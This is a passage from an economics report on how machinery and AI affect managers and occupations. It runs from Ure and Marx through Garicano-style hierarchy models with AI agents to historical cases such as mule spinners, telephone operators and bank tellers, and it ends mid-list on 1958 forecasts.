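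Babbage valued machinery for lowering costs. Andrew Ure, a Scottish chemist who published a defence of the factory system in 1835, also valued it for making workers obey. Skilled cotton spinners had been able to stop a mill by striking, so mill owners asked engineers for a spinning mule that would work without them. In a passage that Marx quotes in *Capital*, Ure welcomed the result as a creation "destined to restore order among the industrious classes". He was too hopeful about this machine, since adult spinners mostly stayed on to mind it. He claimed more generally that machinery gives back to employers an authority that skilled workers had held.

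If so, a machine that sets the pace takes over part of the overseer's job. Algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor, rate or discipline workers, does the same in jobs where no machine sets the pace. Yet Ure still thought managers were necessary. Marx notes that Ure called them, not the owners, the soul of the industrial system. The two opinions are consistent if machinery moves decisions from skilled workers to managers, who would then make more decisions and have fewer arguments with workers.

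James Nasmyth, the engineer who invented the steam hammer, described a different change to a royal commission on trade unions in the 1860s. With self-acting machine tools, he said, a mechanic no longer did the work himself but superintended the machine, which any boy could do. Nasmyth had cut the number of grown men he employed from 1,500 to 750 and made considerably more profit. A mechanic who superintended a machine was not a manager, since he directed nobody and answered for no one else's work, and Nasmyth's account suggests that the mechanic's skill had lost value. A worker who supervises several AI agents is in a similar position, except that checking the agents' work may take a good deal of skill.

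Marx thought about managers more than either. In the first volume of *Capital*, he wrote that a large body of workers under one capitalist needs managers and foremen, as an army needs officers and sergeants. He saw two reasons for this. The first is that any work many people do together needs someone to coordinate it, as an orchestra needs a conductor. The second is that workers and owners have opposed interests, and he thought a workforce that owned its factory would not need the supervision this conflict requires.

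In the third volume of *Capital*, which Friedrich Engels published in 1894 after Marx's death, Marx argued that owners were no longer needed to run firms. He compared the manager to an orchestra conductor, who need not own the instruments, and by the 1860s a company could hire a salaried manager as easily as any other skilled worker. Engels added a case he knew of, in which a manufacturer went bankrupt and his workers took over the factory as a cooperative and hired him as its manager. Marx thus saw salaried managers replacing owners before Schumpeter expected them to replace founders.

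He also expected office workers' pay to fall relative to other pay, because dividing the work of an office left each clerk with less to know and public schooling supplied more people who knew it. This argument applies the Babbage principle to the office. Engels thought events had confirmed the forecast, and pointed to German clerks who spoke three or four languages and could not find work in London at 25 shillings a week. Neither man had wage statistics for clerks or managers as a group, and the historical record is a better test than Engels's anecdote.

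### Control or efficiency

If much supervision exists only because interests conflict, employers may have built hierarchies for their own advantage and not because hierarchies produce more, as the economist Stephen Marglin argued in 1974. *Will the Real Bosses Please Stand Up* (Berg 1988) contrasts Marglin's history of British industry with that of the historian David Landes.

In Marglin's account, merchants in the putting-out system gave materials to families who worked at home, and split the work so finely that no family made a complete product. Only the merchant knew how to buy the materials and sell the goods, so the families could not do without him. Later the factory put the workers under one roof. Marglin argued that both changes survived because they gave the capitalist a place in production from which he could take a share, and that neither had to yield more output from the same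 labour and materials.

The economist Paul Samuelson had already objected that if bosses add nothing, workers should be able to set up on their own and sell at the same price. In a perfectly competitive market it makes no difference who hires whom, so labour could just as well hire capital. Landes answered Marglin along similar lines, saying that specialisation and machinery prevailed because they made goods more cheaply.

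Berg quotes a clear eighteenth-century example of the Babbage principle that supports Landes. Josiah Tucker, a clergyman who wrote on trade, described a Birmingham man stamping metal buttons while a child put each one in place and took it away. The man earned 14 to 18 pence a day and the child one or two, and together they stamped at least twice as many buttons as the man could alone. Two men working alone would have cost 28 to 36 pence for the same output, against 15 to 20 pence for the man and child. But Berg adds that groups like this also disciplined and trained the children, so one arrangement could serve both efficiency and control.

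Berg finds both histories too simple. Samuelson's argument assumes that workers can borrow, but many outworkers were in debt to the merchant who supplied them and so could not buy or sell elsewhere. She gives more weight to the supply of labour. In the East Midlands, where too many people were looking for work, merchants exploited the stocking-knitters severely. In the West Riding of Yorkshire, where access to land kept labour scarcer, independent artisans lasted well into the nineteenth century. Employers therefore did control workers, but they could do so only where workers had few alternatives.

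A third explanation, from the economist Oliver Williamson, is that hierarchy saves the costs of dealing with many separate producers. A factory can check quality, hold smaller stocks and move goods less. Like Marglin, he put organisation before technology, but he thought hierarchy benefited production in general rather than one class.

The explanations imply different threats to managers. If hierarchy exists mainly for control, the threat is software that watches workers. If it exists because managers know things that workers do not, monitoring software will not replace managers, but software that answers workers' questions might.

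### Garicano's model of questions

Most current models of AI and hierarchy start from knowledge. Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production*, assumed that production continually creates problems, some common and some rare. Workers learn to solve the common ones and pass the rest up to specialists. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, described his job this way in 1924, saying that routine details never reached him and that he worked fairly hard "but on exceptions".

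Suppose that each worker meets one problem an hour and can solve a share *F* of them. Each question takes *h* hours of a manager's time. If *n* workers report to her, she receives *n*(1 − *F*) questions an hour, which take *hn*(1 − *F*) hours to answer. Her time is full when this equals one, so

span of control = 1 / (*h*(1 − *F*)).

If a manager takes a quarter of an hour to answer a question and workers solve 60 per cent of problems themselves, her span is 1 / (0.25 × 0.4) = 10 workers. She can answer four questions an hour, and ten workers send her four. If workers learn to solve 80 per cent, she can manage 20, because twenty workers now send her four questions an hour.

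A firm could instead train everyone to solve every problem. Suppose the training takes three years per worker. The manager's ten workers would lose thirty years of work between them, and the firm would gain one producer, the manager, who would no longer need to answer questions. She would need thirty years to make up the lost work, by which time most of the workers would have left. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2014), in *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, quote the economist Harold Demsetz's summary of the idea, "Direction substitutes for education". So anything that makes knowledge easier to acquire weakens the case for having managers.

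AI could enter this model in several ways. The table uses a hypothetical firm that has to deal with 100 problems an hour.

| | Workers | Questions an hour | Managers | Span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| AI helps workers solve 80 per cent | 100 | 20 | 5 | 20 |
| AI halves the time a question takes | 100 | 40 | 5 | 20 |
| AI solves the 50 easiest problems alone | 50 | 40 | 10 | 5 |

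In the last row, the firm loses half its workers but keeps all its managers. The remaining workers face only the harder problems and can solve one in five of them, so each sends up more questions and the span falls to five. Someone who looked only at spans would conclude that the firm had hired managers. The result depends on AI taking only problems that workers could already solve. If it also took some of the 40 that used to reach managers, managers would have less to do.

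Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg think the third row resembles the effect of email and mobile phones from the late 1980s. When questions take less time, the best experts can lead larger teams and earn more. These experts used to lead only good workers, whose knowledge saved them time. That knowledge now saves them less time, so good workers have to compete with people who know less. By the same logic, average managers are at risk when the best ones can take on more people.

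Nobody in the basic model shirks, resists or bargains. Managers only answer questions, so the model leaves out Ure's overseer and Marx's sergeants. It also assumes that nobody can tell in advance who will know the answer to a problem. If software could send each problem straight to someone who knows the answer, a firm would have less reason to arrange people in ranks.

### When AI takes the worker's place or the manager's

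*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) adds AI agents to this model. People differ in how many problems they can solve, and each AI agent can solve a fixed share. Firms have at most two layers, workers and the "solvers" who answer their questions. The effect on people depends on whether AI can solve about as many problems as a worker could before AI was introduced ("basic AI", in Ide and Talamàs's terms) or about as many as a solver could ("advanced AI").

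The outcome can be calculated from the values they use for illustration. Knowledge is spread evenly, so the least able person can solve no problems alone, the average person can solve half and the most able can solve all of them. Answering a question takes half an hour. Before AI, people above some cutoff *c* are solvers and the rest are workers. The time solvers have must equal the time needed to answer workers' questions, so 0.5 × (*c* − *c*²/2) = 1 − *c*, which gives *c* = 0.764. Basic AI solves 42.5 per cent of problems and advanced AI 85 per cent. Pay is measured in solved problems per hour.

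| | Before AI | Basic AI | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers who get help | 76.4% | 42.5% | 85.0% |
| People working alone | none | 10.8% | none |
| Solvers helping people | 23.6% | 16.7% | 10.2% |
| Solvers helping AI agents | none | 30.0% | 4.8% |
| Pay of the least able person | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| Pay of the most able person | 1.58 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

With basic AI, firms use AI agents for routine work and need more solvers to help them, so people move up into solving. With advanced AI, the agents answer questions, and the less able solvers move down into routine work. Ide and Talamàs stress this contrast, but the share of people who are managers as this report defines them, meaning people who help other people, falls in both cases, from about 24 per cent to 17 or 10. With basic AI, all the existing solvers end up helping only software, and only newly promoted solvers help people.

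The person who knows exactly as much as the AI always loses pay. Under basic AI, pay for someone who can solve 42.5 per cent of problems falls from 0.58 to 0.425, the price of an AI agent that does the same. Under advanced AI, pay for someone who can solve 85 per cent falls from 1.00 to 0.85. Restrepo's ceiling on wages applies here too, except that everyone who knows more than the AI can use it as staff. The most able solver has 8.5 workers before AI and 3.5 agents under basic AI, but she still earns more because the agents cost so much less.

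The result changes again if AI can advise but, for technical or legal reasons, cannot do production work. Because such an AI has no other use, its advice costs almost nothing, and workers keep nearly all that it adds. The least able person would earn 0.425 with a basic adviser and 0.85 with an advanced one. A rule restricting AI to advice would therefore help the least able workers, but the most able would earn less than if AI could also do routine work for them. Total output would also be lower, because some computing capacity would stand idle.

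These results assume that computing power is so plentiful that some agents have to work alone, which fixes the price of an agent at what it produces alone. They also assume that there is always more work to do, so nobody is unemployed. Ide and Talamàs also consider the case where there is more computing power than work for it to do, and everyone who knows less than the AI loses their job.

The limit of two layers also matters, because a question can go up only once. If workers could instead ask an advanced AI adviser first, and take to a person only what it could not answer, that person could look after about 27 workers instead of ten. This uses Garicano's formula with a quarter of an hour per question (1 / (0.25 × 0.15)). The two-layer rule therefore leaves out one way AI could remove managers, by answering staff questions before they reach a manager.

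The model also ranks people and AI on one scale of knowledge. *The Turing Valley* (2024) drops this assumption and gives knowledge two dimensions. Suppose a staffing problem has a legal side and a personal side, whose difficulties are independent. An AI can handle 90 per cent of the legal difficulties and 30 per cent of the personal ones, and a manager 40 and 80 per cent. Alone, the AI solves 27 per cent of problems (0.9 × 0.3) and the manager 32 per cent. If the firm can give each problem to whichever of them can solve it, they solve 47 per cent. If they can combine what they know on a single problem, they solve 72 per cent. If knowledge had only one dimension, whoever knew less would add nothing. A manager whose knowledge differs from the AI's can therefore keep a role they would lose in the simpler model.

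### Flatter hierarchies

Two models from 2026 deal directly with the number of layers and the width of spans. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) uses the task model's cost comparison but adds a charge for risk to both the human and the software cost. If an hour of report-writing costs £28 from a manager and £4 from software, the firm gives the work to the software unless the software's mistakes cost at least £24 more than the manager's.

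In their model, deep hierarchies are expensive because a manager's pay rises with the number of layers. Suppose each managerial layer adds 10 percentage points to the pay gap between adjacent ranks. With three layers, each rank earns 30 per cent more than the one below, and the top manager earns 2.2 times what a front-line worker does. With two layers, the gap is 20 per cent and the top manager earns 1.44 times as much as a front-line worker. Removing a layer therefore saves that layer's salaries and lowers the pay of the remaining managers.

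Banerjee and colleagues conclude that AI makes the cheapest hierarchy no deeper than before, and that spans must widen if it gets shallower. The second conclusion is arithmetic. A firm with 1,000 front-line workers and three layers of managers has an average span of ten, because 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000. With two layers, the average must be about 32. The first conclusion rests on an assumption that AI allows any firm with more layers than is best for a human organisation to remove one without raising costs, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption does not follow from AI's being cheaper, and they do not claim that every firm will flatten.

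Their result that AI threatens middle managers most is also conditional. They multiply a firm's incentive to replace each rank by the feasibility of replacing it. The incentive is highest at the top, where pay is highest, but feasibility is lowest there because senior people carry the most accountability. With invented scores, the top might rate 4 × 0.1 = 0.4, middle managers 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 and front-line workers 1 × 0.9 = 0.9, which makes middle managers the most exposed. If middle managers' feasibility score is 0.4 instead of 0.6, they rate 0.8 and front-line workers become the most exposed. The result depends on how quickly feasibility rises down the ranks, which the model takes as given.

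### A limit on spans

Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, asks what happens if some decisions always need a person. In his model each subordinate takes up a share of a manager's time. AI shrinks the routine part of that share but not a remaining floor, *f*. If the share starts at *c*₀ and the firm has an amount *K* of AI, the share becomes

*c* = *f* + (*c*₀ − *f*) / (1 + *K*),

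when one unit of AI is enough to halve the routine part. The span is 1/*c*. To find the number of managers for *N* workers, one adds up the layers, *N*/*S* + *N*/*S*² and so on, where *S* is the span. The sum is *N*/(*S* − 1). Farach's illustration starts from *c*₀ = 0.3 and uses a floor of 0.06. For 1,000 workers this gives:

| Amount of AI | Span, no floor | Managers | Span, floor of 0.06 | Managers |
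|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3 | 429 | 3.3 | 429 |
| 5 | 20 | 53 | 10 | 111 |
| 10 | 37 | 28 | 12 | 89 |
| 100 | 337 | 3 | 16 | 67 |
| No limit | no limit | none | 16.7 | 64 |

At first, spans rise and managers disappear quickly in both versions. The versions differ only later, when the floor stops the span from rising above 1/0.06, or 16.7. By then the firm has lost 85 per cent of its managers, so a floor of this size keeps the occupation from disappearing but not from shrinking severely.

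A floor of 0.06 means that each subordinate needs 2 hours 24 minutes of a manager's 40-hour week for decisions that AI cannot shorten. If the true figure were half an hour, the span could reach 80. Farach states that he assumed the floor, and that his numbers illustrate the model and are not evidence about firms. He also corrected an earlier version of the paper, in which he wrote that a floor would not change his conclusions about pay. He now finds that AI widens the pay gaps between managers only for a time if they all have the same floor, and that lasting gaps require floors that differ between managers. Both findings assume that managers' pay depends on the size of their teams.

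To cap a manager's span in Farach's sense, the floor also has to apply to each subordinate. Preparing a budget takes about as long for twenty people as for ten, so it takes up a manager's time without capping her span. The time spent on appraisals, grievances and dismissals grows with the number of people. Farach suggests checking whether the review time per subordinate persists once routine work is automated.

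It is less clear why a floor should exist. It might come from uncertainty, when nobody can know which choice is right until much later. Farach cites a test in which AI models picked the better course 62 per cent of the time when the evidence was already available, and 21 per cent when it would appear only after substantial further work. The test covered software and research decisions, not managers' decisions. Training improved the models' scores, so a floor that comes from uncertainty may fall. The floor might also come from the demand that a person answer for a decision. Better AI would not lower that floor, but a change in the law or in what staff will accept could.

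## What happened to occupations that machines entered

Economists chose the spans and floors in these models to illustrate an argument. For older machines there are measurements, and the most detailed come from an American government study, *Hand and Machine Labor*. Congress ordered it in 1894, when men who remembered the old methods could still describe them.

Carroll Wright, the Commissioner of Labor, published the results in 1899 in two volumes of almost 1,600 pages. They cover 672 products, 626 of them manufactured goods. For each product, his agents compared an establishment that used old hand methods with one that used the most modern machinery. They listed every operation in order, with its workers, tools, power source and time, and noted which hand operation matched which machine operation. Wright lamented that nobody could add up the figures, but the economic historians Jeremy Atack,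 Robert Margo and Paul Rhode have since digitised the tables and done so.

### Shoes in 72 tasks and in 173

*"Automation" of Manufacturing in the Late Nineteenth Century* (Atack, Margo and Rhode, 2019) describes a comparison between a shoemaker who made a single pair of men's laced shoes and a factory that made 1,500 pairs. The agents scaled both to 100 pairs. The shoemaker's work involved 72 tasks and the factory's 173, of which 80 used steam power. Selecting and sorting the leather was one task for the shoemaker and eight for the factory. The shoemaker also carved a last, the wooden form on which a shoe is shaped, for every customer, which took 54 minutes a pair, or about 91 hours for 100 pairs. The factory bought standard lasts from a specialist supplier, so part of the labour it saved had moved to another firm, though each last served for thousands of pairs.

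The table shows what happened to tasks across 610 manufactured products.

| | Share of hand tasks | Share of hand time | Share of machine tasks | Share of machine time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanished | 4% | 3% | | |
| Matched one to one | 67% | 60% | 46% | 56% |
| Split, merged or rearranged | 28% | 37% | 21% | 28% |
| New | | | 33% | 16% |

Very few kinds of hand work disappeared, and a third of the work done in factories was new. In a slightly smaller sample from the same volumes, Atack and his colleagues counted 329 hand operations that disappeared and 3,275 machine operations with no hand equivalent.

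They conclude that new tasks raised the demand for labour on balance, because these took a share of factory time five times as large as the share of hand time that the vanished tasks had taken. But the shares are of very different totals, since a factory needed on average about 14 hours to make what took 100 hours by hand. New tasks took 16 per cent of the 14 hours, or a little over two hours, while the vanished tasks had taken three. This calculation is rough because it multiplies averages over hundreds of products, but it suggests that the new tasks offset none of the roughly 85 hours that factories saved on everything else.

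Growth in output did far more to keep people employed. A product that needs 14 hours of labour instead of 100 has to sell about seven times as much to keep the same number of people at work. American manufacturers evidently managed this, because manufacturing's share of the workforce rose from under 12 per cent in 1820 to 26 per cent in 1920, according to Bessen's *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (2016).

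### Power, division of labour and overseers

Atack, Margo and Rhode (2022) calculated in *Mechanization Takes Command?* that factory workers took on average 17.2 per cent as long as hand workers on the operations that the agents could match. Only 55 per cent of those operations used steam or water power in the factory. Comparing powered with unpowered operations in the making of the same product, Atack and colleagues found that power cut the time by about 65 per cent on top of the gain common to both. Averaged over all operations, power alone would have cut the time to about 56 per cent of the hand time, and other changes cut it further to 17 per cent. By this reckoning, power explains about a third of the gain.

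That may overstate the machines' effect, because owners probably mechanised first where they expected to save most. To correct for this, the researchers gave a colleague who knew the history of technology a list of the verbs that described the hand operations. The colleague judged, from the list alone, which activities could have been mechanised by 1900, and chose "cutting" and "sewing" but not "marking" or "overseeing". When the researchers used only the differences in mechanisation that these judgements predicted, the share of the gain attributed to power fell to about a quarter.

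Finer division of labour accounts for another 16 per cent of the gain. Other measured differences, such as larger batches and shorter working days, account for about 15. These are associations, and a third of the gain is unexplained.

Division of labour also did more than machines to replace skilled workers with less skilled ones, as the Babbage principle implies. In the published version of *De-skilling*, Atack and his colleagues found that less skilled people did more of the work in 36 per cent of the matched operations. Powered machinery explains only 16 per cent of that change, and division of labour explains considerably more.

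About a fifth of the new factory tasks consisted of overseeing work or of inspecting, finishing and packing goods. Factories needed these tasks because, once the work was divided, no single worker was responsible for a whole product, such as a shoe. In a rake factory with six men, the last of the sixteen operations was "inspecting rakes and overseeing the establishment". This took 24 minutes per dozen rakes, ten times as long as cutting the iron for them.

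We cannot tell from the study how much managing grew in total, because the fifth includes packers and the agents recorded only the shop floor. As Atack, Margo and Rhode (2023) explain in an earlier version of *De-skilling*, the tables include hardly any office workers. Census figures they quote help fill the gap. Between 1850 and 1910, skilled manual workers' share of American manufacturing jobs fell by 17 percentage points, while the share of machine operatives and labourers rose by only 7. The other ten points must have gone to white-collar staff, since the classification has no other group. The economists Lawrence Katz and Robert Margo, who compiled the figures, think that bigger establishments needed more record-keeping and scheduling.

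Wright's agents sought out the most advanced factories instead of drawing a random sample. For about three-quarters of the products they had to rely on older hand records or on people who had once worked by hand, and the hand data are on average 27 years older than the factory data. The agents recorded each establishment's output but not its prices, its revenue or any costs except labour, so the tables cannot show whether a factory sold enough extra shoes to create more jobs than its machines replaced. It is also impossible to trace what became of the shoemakers, because the published volumes leave out workers' names and officials later destroyed the original forms.

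A study of tasks can miss what happens to an occupation, as the case of blacksmiths shows. Blacksmiths had made many of the products in the tables, including rakes and wagon parts. Specialised factories took over these products, and village smiths turned to repairs or closed their shops. By the end of the century the manufacturing census no longer listed blacksmithing as a trade, although people were still cutting and shaping iron.

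### How many occupations disappeared

Bessen traced what had become of the 271 occupations in the 1950 American census by 2010. He attributes only one disappearance, that of the lift operator, largely to automation. According to a Fox News summary of his count, *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950*, 32 other occupations disappeared because demand fell and five because they became obsolete, which leaves more than 230 that still existed in some form.

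Bessen argues that automation is nearly always partial, so higher sales can make up for the labour a machine saves. He also points to 37 occupations that two Oxford researchers, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, judged fully automatable in 2013. They included accountants, loan officers and couriers, and three years later none had been fully automated.

The count of occupations is a poor measure of how many people lost their work. An occupation counts as surviving as long as the census keeps a category for it, so telephone operators survive although nearly all their jobs have gone. Each occupation also counts once, whatever its size. Telegraph operators lost their work too, but they fall under obsolescence rather than automation because the telephone replaced the telegram instead of sending it automatically.

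Job counts are less reassuring than counts of job titles. Robert Atkinson and John Wu traced the growth and decline of American occupations since 1850 for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. According to ITIF's *US Labor Market Experiencing Unprecedented Calm* (2017), technology did not directly create more jobs than it eliminated in any decade, and between 2010 and 2015 it created about six for every ten it eliminated. Total employment still grew through most of the period, so the other jobs must have come from elsewhere, such as a growing population with more money to spend. The figures end in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT was released.

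### Hand-loom weavers

Ricardo watched hand-loom weavers' wages collapse while he was changing his mind about machinery, but the number of weavers held up much longer. The statistician George Henry Wood estimated that British cotton had about 240,000 hand-loom weavers in both 1820 and 1830, some 43,000 in 1850 and 3,000 in the early 1860s. The number of power looms rose from 14,150 in 1820 to about 100,000 in 1833 and 250,000 in 1850.

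Hand-loom weavers lasted through the 1820s partly because their wages had fallen so low, as Marx's adoption rule predicts. Many of the firms that sent yarn out to them were spinning mills. From the 1820s to the 1840s, a large number of these mills built their own power-loom sheds, as Lazonick (1983) recounts in *Industrial Organization and Technological Change*.

Bessen estimates that machines removed 98 per cent of the labour in a yard of cloth, but that the number of weaving jobs rose in the same century because cheaper cloth sold in far larger quantities. Output had to grow more than fiftyfold for this to happen. Weavers would appear on lists of occupations from both 1800 and 1900, but many of the new weavers were women and young people in factories, and the men who had worked at home did not generally get those jobs.

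### Mule spinners

Ure hoped the self-acting mule would bring cotton spinners to order. Richard Roberts of Manchester patented it in 1825 and improved it in 1830. On the older mule, the spinner pushed a heavy carriage back by hand and controlled the winding of the yarn, which took strength and long practice. The self-actor did both under power. It was supposed to end the spinners' occupation, but the adult men stayed on as "minders". Each ran a pair of mules with the help of younger assistants called piecers, who joined broken threads. The occupation survived into the 1960s.

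William Lazonick, an economist who studies business history, argued in a 1979 article on the self-acting mule that the minders lost much of their craft to the machine but kept their place because they supervised. The minder recruited his piecers, kept them at work and paid them out of what the mill paid him for the yarn. A mill owner who dismissed the minders would have had to find somebody else to do this.

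In 1891 a mule spinner in Massachusetts earned 32 per cent more than a minder in Oldham and 174 per cent more than the minder's senior assistant, the "big piecer", according to Lazonick's *Production Relations, Labor Productivity, and Choice of Technique* (1981). The minder therefore earned about twice as much as the big piecer (2.74 / 1.32), and the 1897 figures give the same ratio. A mill could have saved a good deal by promoting piecers to run the mules at piecers' wages. Some Lancashire employers and some piecers tried to break up the minder-piecer system, but they failed.

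Lazonick's critics doubt that the machine made the spinner's skill unnecessary. The historian Mary Freifeld argued in 1986 that the self-actor was never fully automatic. The minder had to keep adjusting the winding as the yarn built up, and a mistake could spoil the yarn on hundreds of spindles at once. If she is right, mill owners kept the minders because they needed people who understood the mule. Other historians give more credit to the spinners' union, which by the late nineteenth century was bargaining over printed lists of piece rates. The union explains the minders' later pay better than it explains their survival in the 1830s and 1840s, when many mills bought their first self-actors and the spinners had recently lost major strikes.

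Supervision is hard to separate from skill because the same man adjusted the mule and ran the team. Freifeld's argument explains why a mill needed a skilled man at each pair of mules, but not why it left him to hire and pay the assistants. Lazonick's argument explains that, but a supervisor who could not adjust a mule would have been little use. The self-actor most likely took over the spinner's heaviest task and left him several others, including supervision.

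The ring frame eventually replaced the mule. It spun continuously, and less skilled workers could tend it. American mills switched quickly, and by 1913 rings made up 87 per cent of their spindles, against 19 per cent in Britain. Lazonick's 1983 article gives the British figure.

| Year | Mule spindles (millions) | Ring spindles (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1913 | 47.9 | 11.4 |
| 1937 | 28.0 | 10.8 |
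| 1955 | 14.5 | 10.9 |
| 1963 | 1.6 | 5.6 |
| 1971 | 0.2 | 3.3 |

Most of Britain's mule spindles disappeared because British firms lost their customers to foreign mills, and nothing replaced the mules at home. A ring spindle made more yarn than a mule spindle, but Britain had slightly fewer ring spindles in 1955 than in 1913. Mule minders therefore lost their jobs to competitors' machines, much as workers at French firms without robots did. In the late 1950s, a government scheme paid to scrap many of the remaining mules.

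Economic historians disagree about why British mills kept the mule for so long. Lazonick blames the structure of the industry, in which separate firms spun and wove, often in different towns, and traded through the Manchester Exchange. Ring yarn came on heavy wooden bobbins that were expensive to send to a distant weaver. Lars Sandberg had argued that rings saved American mills more in labour costs than they saved British ones. Lazonick replied that Sandberg's figures were wrong and that the labour saving favoured rings in both countries. Other historians stress that Lancashire sold a lot of fine yarn, which suited the mule, and exported much of its yarn. Ciliberto (2010) notes in *Were British Cotton Entrepreneurs Technologically Backward?* that still others have seen the delay as evidence of conservative management.

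None of these explanations depends on the minder's role as a supervisor. That role may have helped him keep his job when mills adopted the self-actor, but it did not do so when they adopted the ring frame. Ring rooms also needed supervision, and mills employed overseers to direct the mostly female workers there, so supervisory work continued after the minders were gone.

### Telephone and lift operators

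Telephone operators spent most of their day connecting callers, which an automatic exchange could do for local calls without them. The first automatic exchange opened in La Porte, Indiana, in 1892, but the telephone company AT&T did not begin converting its large city exchanges until 1919. By 1940 more than half of the American network was automatic. About 235,000 women still worked as operators at the 1930 census, and there were roughly 350,000 operators in total around 1950, because people were making many more calls and long-distance calls still needed an operator. Customers began dialling long-distance calls themselves in the 1950s. Today American employers report only a few thousand telephone operators.

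Lift operators had an even narrower job, which was to stop at the right floor and work the doors. According to Al Día's *Will robots dis-employ us all?*, the United States had none in 1860, because builders could not yet put up tall steel-framed buildings, and 114,473 in 1950. The manufacturer Otis developed self-service lifts in the 1920s, but they spread only after the Second World War, partly because passengers were nervous about them. Fox News dates the first automatic lift to 1900 and says the public took five decades to accept the technology. In September 1945, a strike by operators and other building workers in New York left office towers without a lift service, which gave landlords a reason to change sooner.

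Once lifts ran by themselves, adding more lifts could not bring back the operators' jobs. Telephone operators also lost their work, but more slowly, because machines took over one kind of call at a time. While some calls still needed an operator, growth in calls added jobs.

### Bank tellers

American banks began installing cash machines around 1970 and had them nearly everywhere by the 1990s. Bessen made bank tellers a well-known example of an occupation that survived a machine. In his 2015 book *Learning by Doing*, he reported that the average number of tellers in an urban branch fell from 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004, while banks opened 43 per cent more urban branches because each was cheaper to run. Together these figures imply that urban teller jobs fell by only about 7 per cent, from 2,000 to 1,859 for every 100 branches open in 1988. In his 2016 paper, he found that the number of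 full-time-equivalent tellers had grown by 2 per cent a year since 2000, faster than the whole labour force.

Cash machines do not explain all of the earlier growth in bank employment. Bessen acknowledges that deregulation caused some of it, and in the 1990s Congress made it easier for banks to open branches across state lines. His data end in the early 2010s and do not show the later fall in teller employment. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey of employers, the number of tellers fell from about 600,000 in 2007 to about 350,000 in 2022. Customers had begun to pay bills and deposit cheques on their phones, so they visited branches less, and banks closed many of them.

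Cash machines took over one of the tellers' tasks but did not replace the branch. Mobile banking gave people less reason to visit one. It affected tellers much as the railway affected mail-coach drivers, which also fits Bessen's idea that demand can become inelastic. Cheaper branches increased employment only while there were neighbourhoods where people still wanted one.

### What became of the people

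*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compares American cities that switched to dialled telephone calls at different dates. The number of young women working as telephone operators fell by at least half when a city changed over. Young women who reached working age afterwards were no less likely to have a job than those in other cities, because offices hired more typists and secretaries, and restaurants and other services also hired more staff.

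Compensation in this case worked for a city's young women as a group but failed many of the women who were already operators. Many operators changed their names when they married, so Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees from a genealogy website to link them from one census to the next. Ten years after a changeover, former operators were more likely than comparable women elsewhere to have a lower-paid occupation or no job at all. This is close to Marx's suggestion, in discussing freed labour and capital, that new openings mostly help the people who come after the displaced workers.

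*Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (Edin, Evans, Graetz and colleagues, 2023) uses Swedish records to follow people whose occupations in the mid-1980s later lost more than a quarter of their jobs. It compares them with similar people in other occupations, and for men it can also allow for differences in the ability tests they took for military service. Between 1986 and 2013 the people in declining occupations earned on average 2 to 5 per cent less in total, equivalent to between six and seventeen months' pay. Those who started among the lowest earners in their occupation lost 8 to 11 per cent, or between two and three years' pay.

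These averages are smaller than many people would expect, and Sweden may be a favourable case because it has generous unemployment benefits and retraining. Most of the occupations also shrank over decades, so employers could often let numbers fall as people retired. Sudden dismissal costs workers far more. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan (1993), in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, studied long-serving workers who left struggling firms in Pennsylvania in the early 1980s. More than five years later, they still earned about 25 per cent less than they would have expected. The studies measure different events, since a firm can collapse in a growing industry, but together they support Schumpeter's preference for a slow retreat.

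### Which occupations lasted

Historians choose cases like these because they are striking, so the cases cannot show how often an occupation survives. Bessen's 2016 paper tests this more broadly, using detailed occupational categories for the United States from 1980 to 2013. Employment grew about 1.7 per cent a year faster in an occupation with average computer use than in one without computers, even in routine and middle-paid work. But an occupation grew more slowly when other workers in its industry used computers more, and after allowing for this the gain was only about 0.45 per cent a year. These are associations, and employers may have bought more computers for occupations that were already growing.

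Typesetting is an example of the second effect. Designers used to send page layouts to typesetters and correct what came back. In the 1980s, desktop publishing software let designers set the type themselves and make corrections as they went. Somebody still had to arrange the type on the page, but typesetters' jobs disappeared and graphic designers' jobs increased.

In the cases above, the best predictor of what happened to an occupation is whether the machine left any of its work for people. Lift operators had nothing left to do, and operators of local telephone exchanges had very little. Weavers and tellers still did some of the work on each unit of output, so their numbers could grow while sales grew fast enough. Tellers lost that protection when customers found another way to bank. The minders were harder to replace because they had several duties, but supervision seems to have helped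 them only when combined with their knowledge of the mule, and only while the mill was selling yarn.

All these occupations lasted for decades after the first working machine appeared. Weavers' low wages, nervous lift passengers, and the cost of replacing telephone exchanges and spinning mules all delayed the change. Software should face less delay from replacement costs, since firms can subscribe to it without scrapping equipment. It is less clear how much staff, customers and the law will slow it down.

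Managers resemble minders more than lift operators, because they do several kinds of work, including looking after other people. What happened to typesetters may be the more useful warning. If a warehouse team can use software to draw up its own rota and report its own results, those tasks pass from the team leader to people whose main job is moving goods. The team leader could then lose much of the job even though other people still do some of the work on rotas and reports.

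## Firm records on computers, robots and managers

Typesetters lost their work to software in the 1980s. Two forecasts made when American firms were buying their first computers had predicted upheaval for managers in that decade.

### Two forecasts for the 1980s

Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler, who both taught in American business schools, published "Management in the 1980's" in the Harvard Business Review in 1958. They expected that by then

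- large firms would take back to the top many decisions that they had handed down to their divisions;
- top managers would do more of the planning and innovating;
- many middle managers' jobs would become more routine, with lower status and pay, while a smaller number of middle managers moved up into the top group;
- it would become harder to rise from the middle of a firm to the top.

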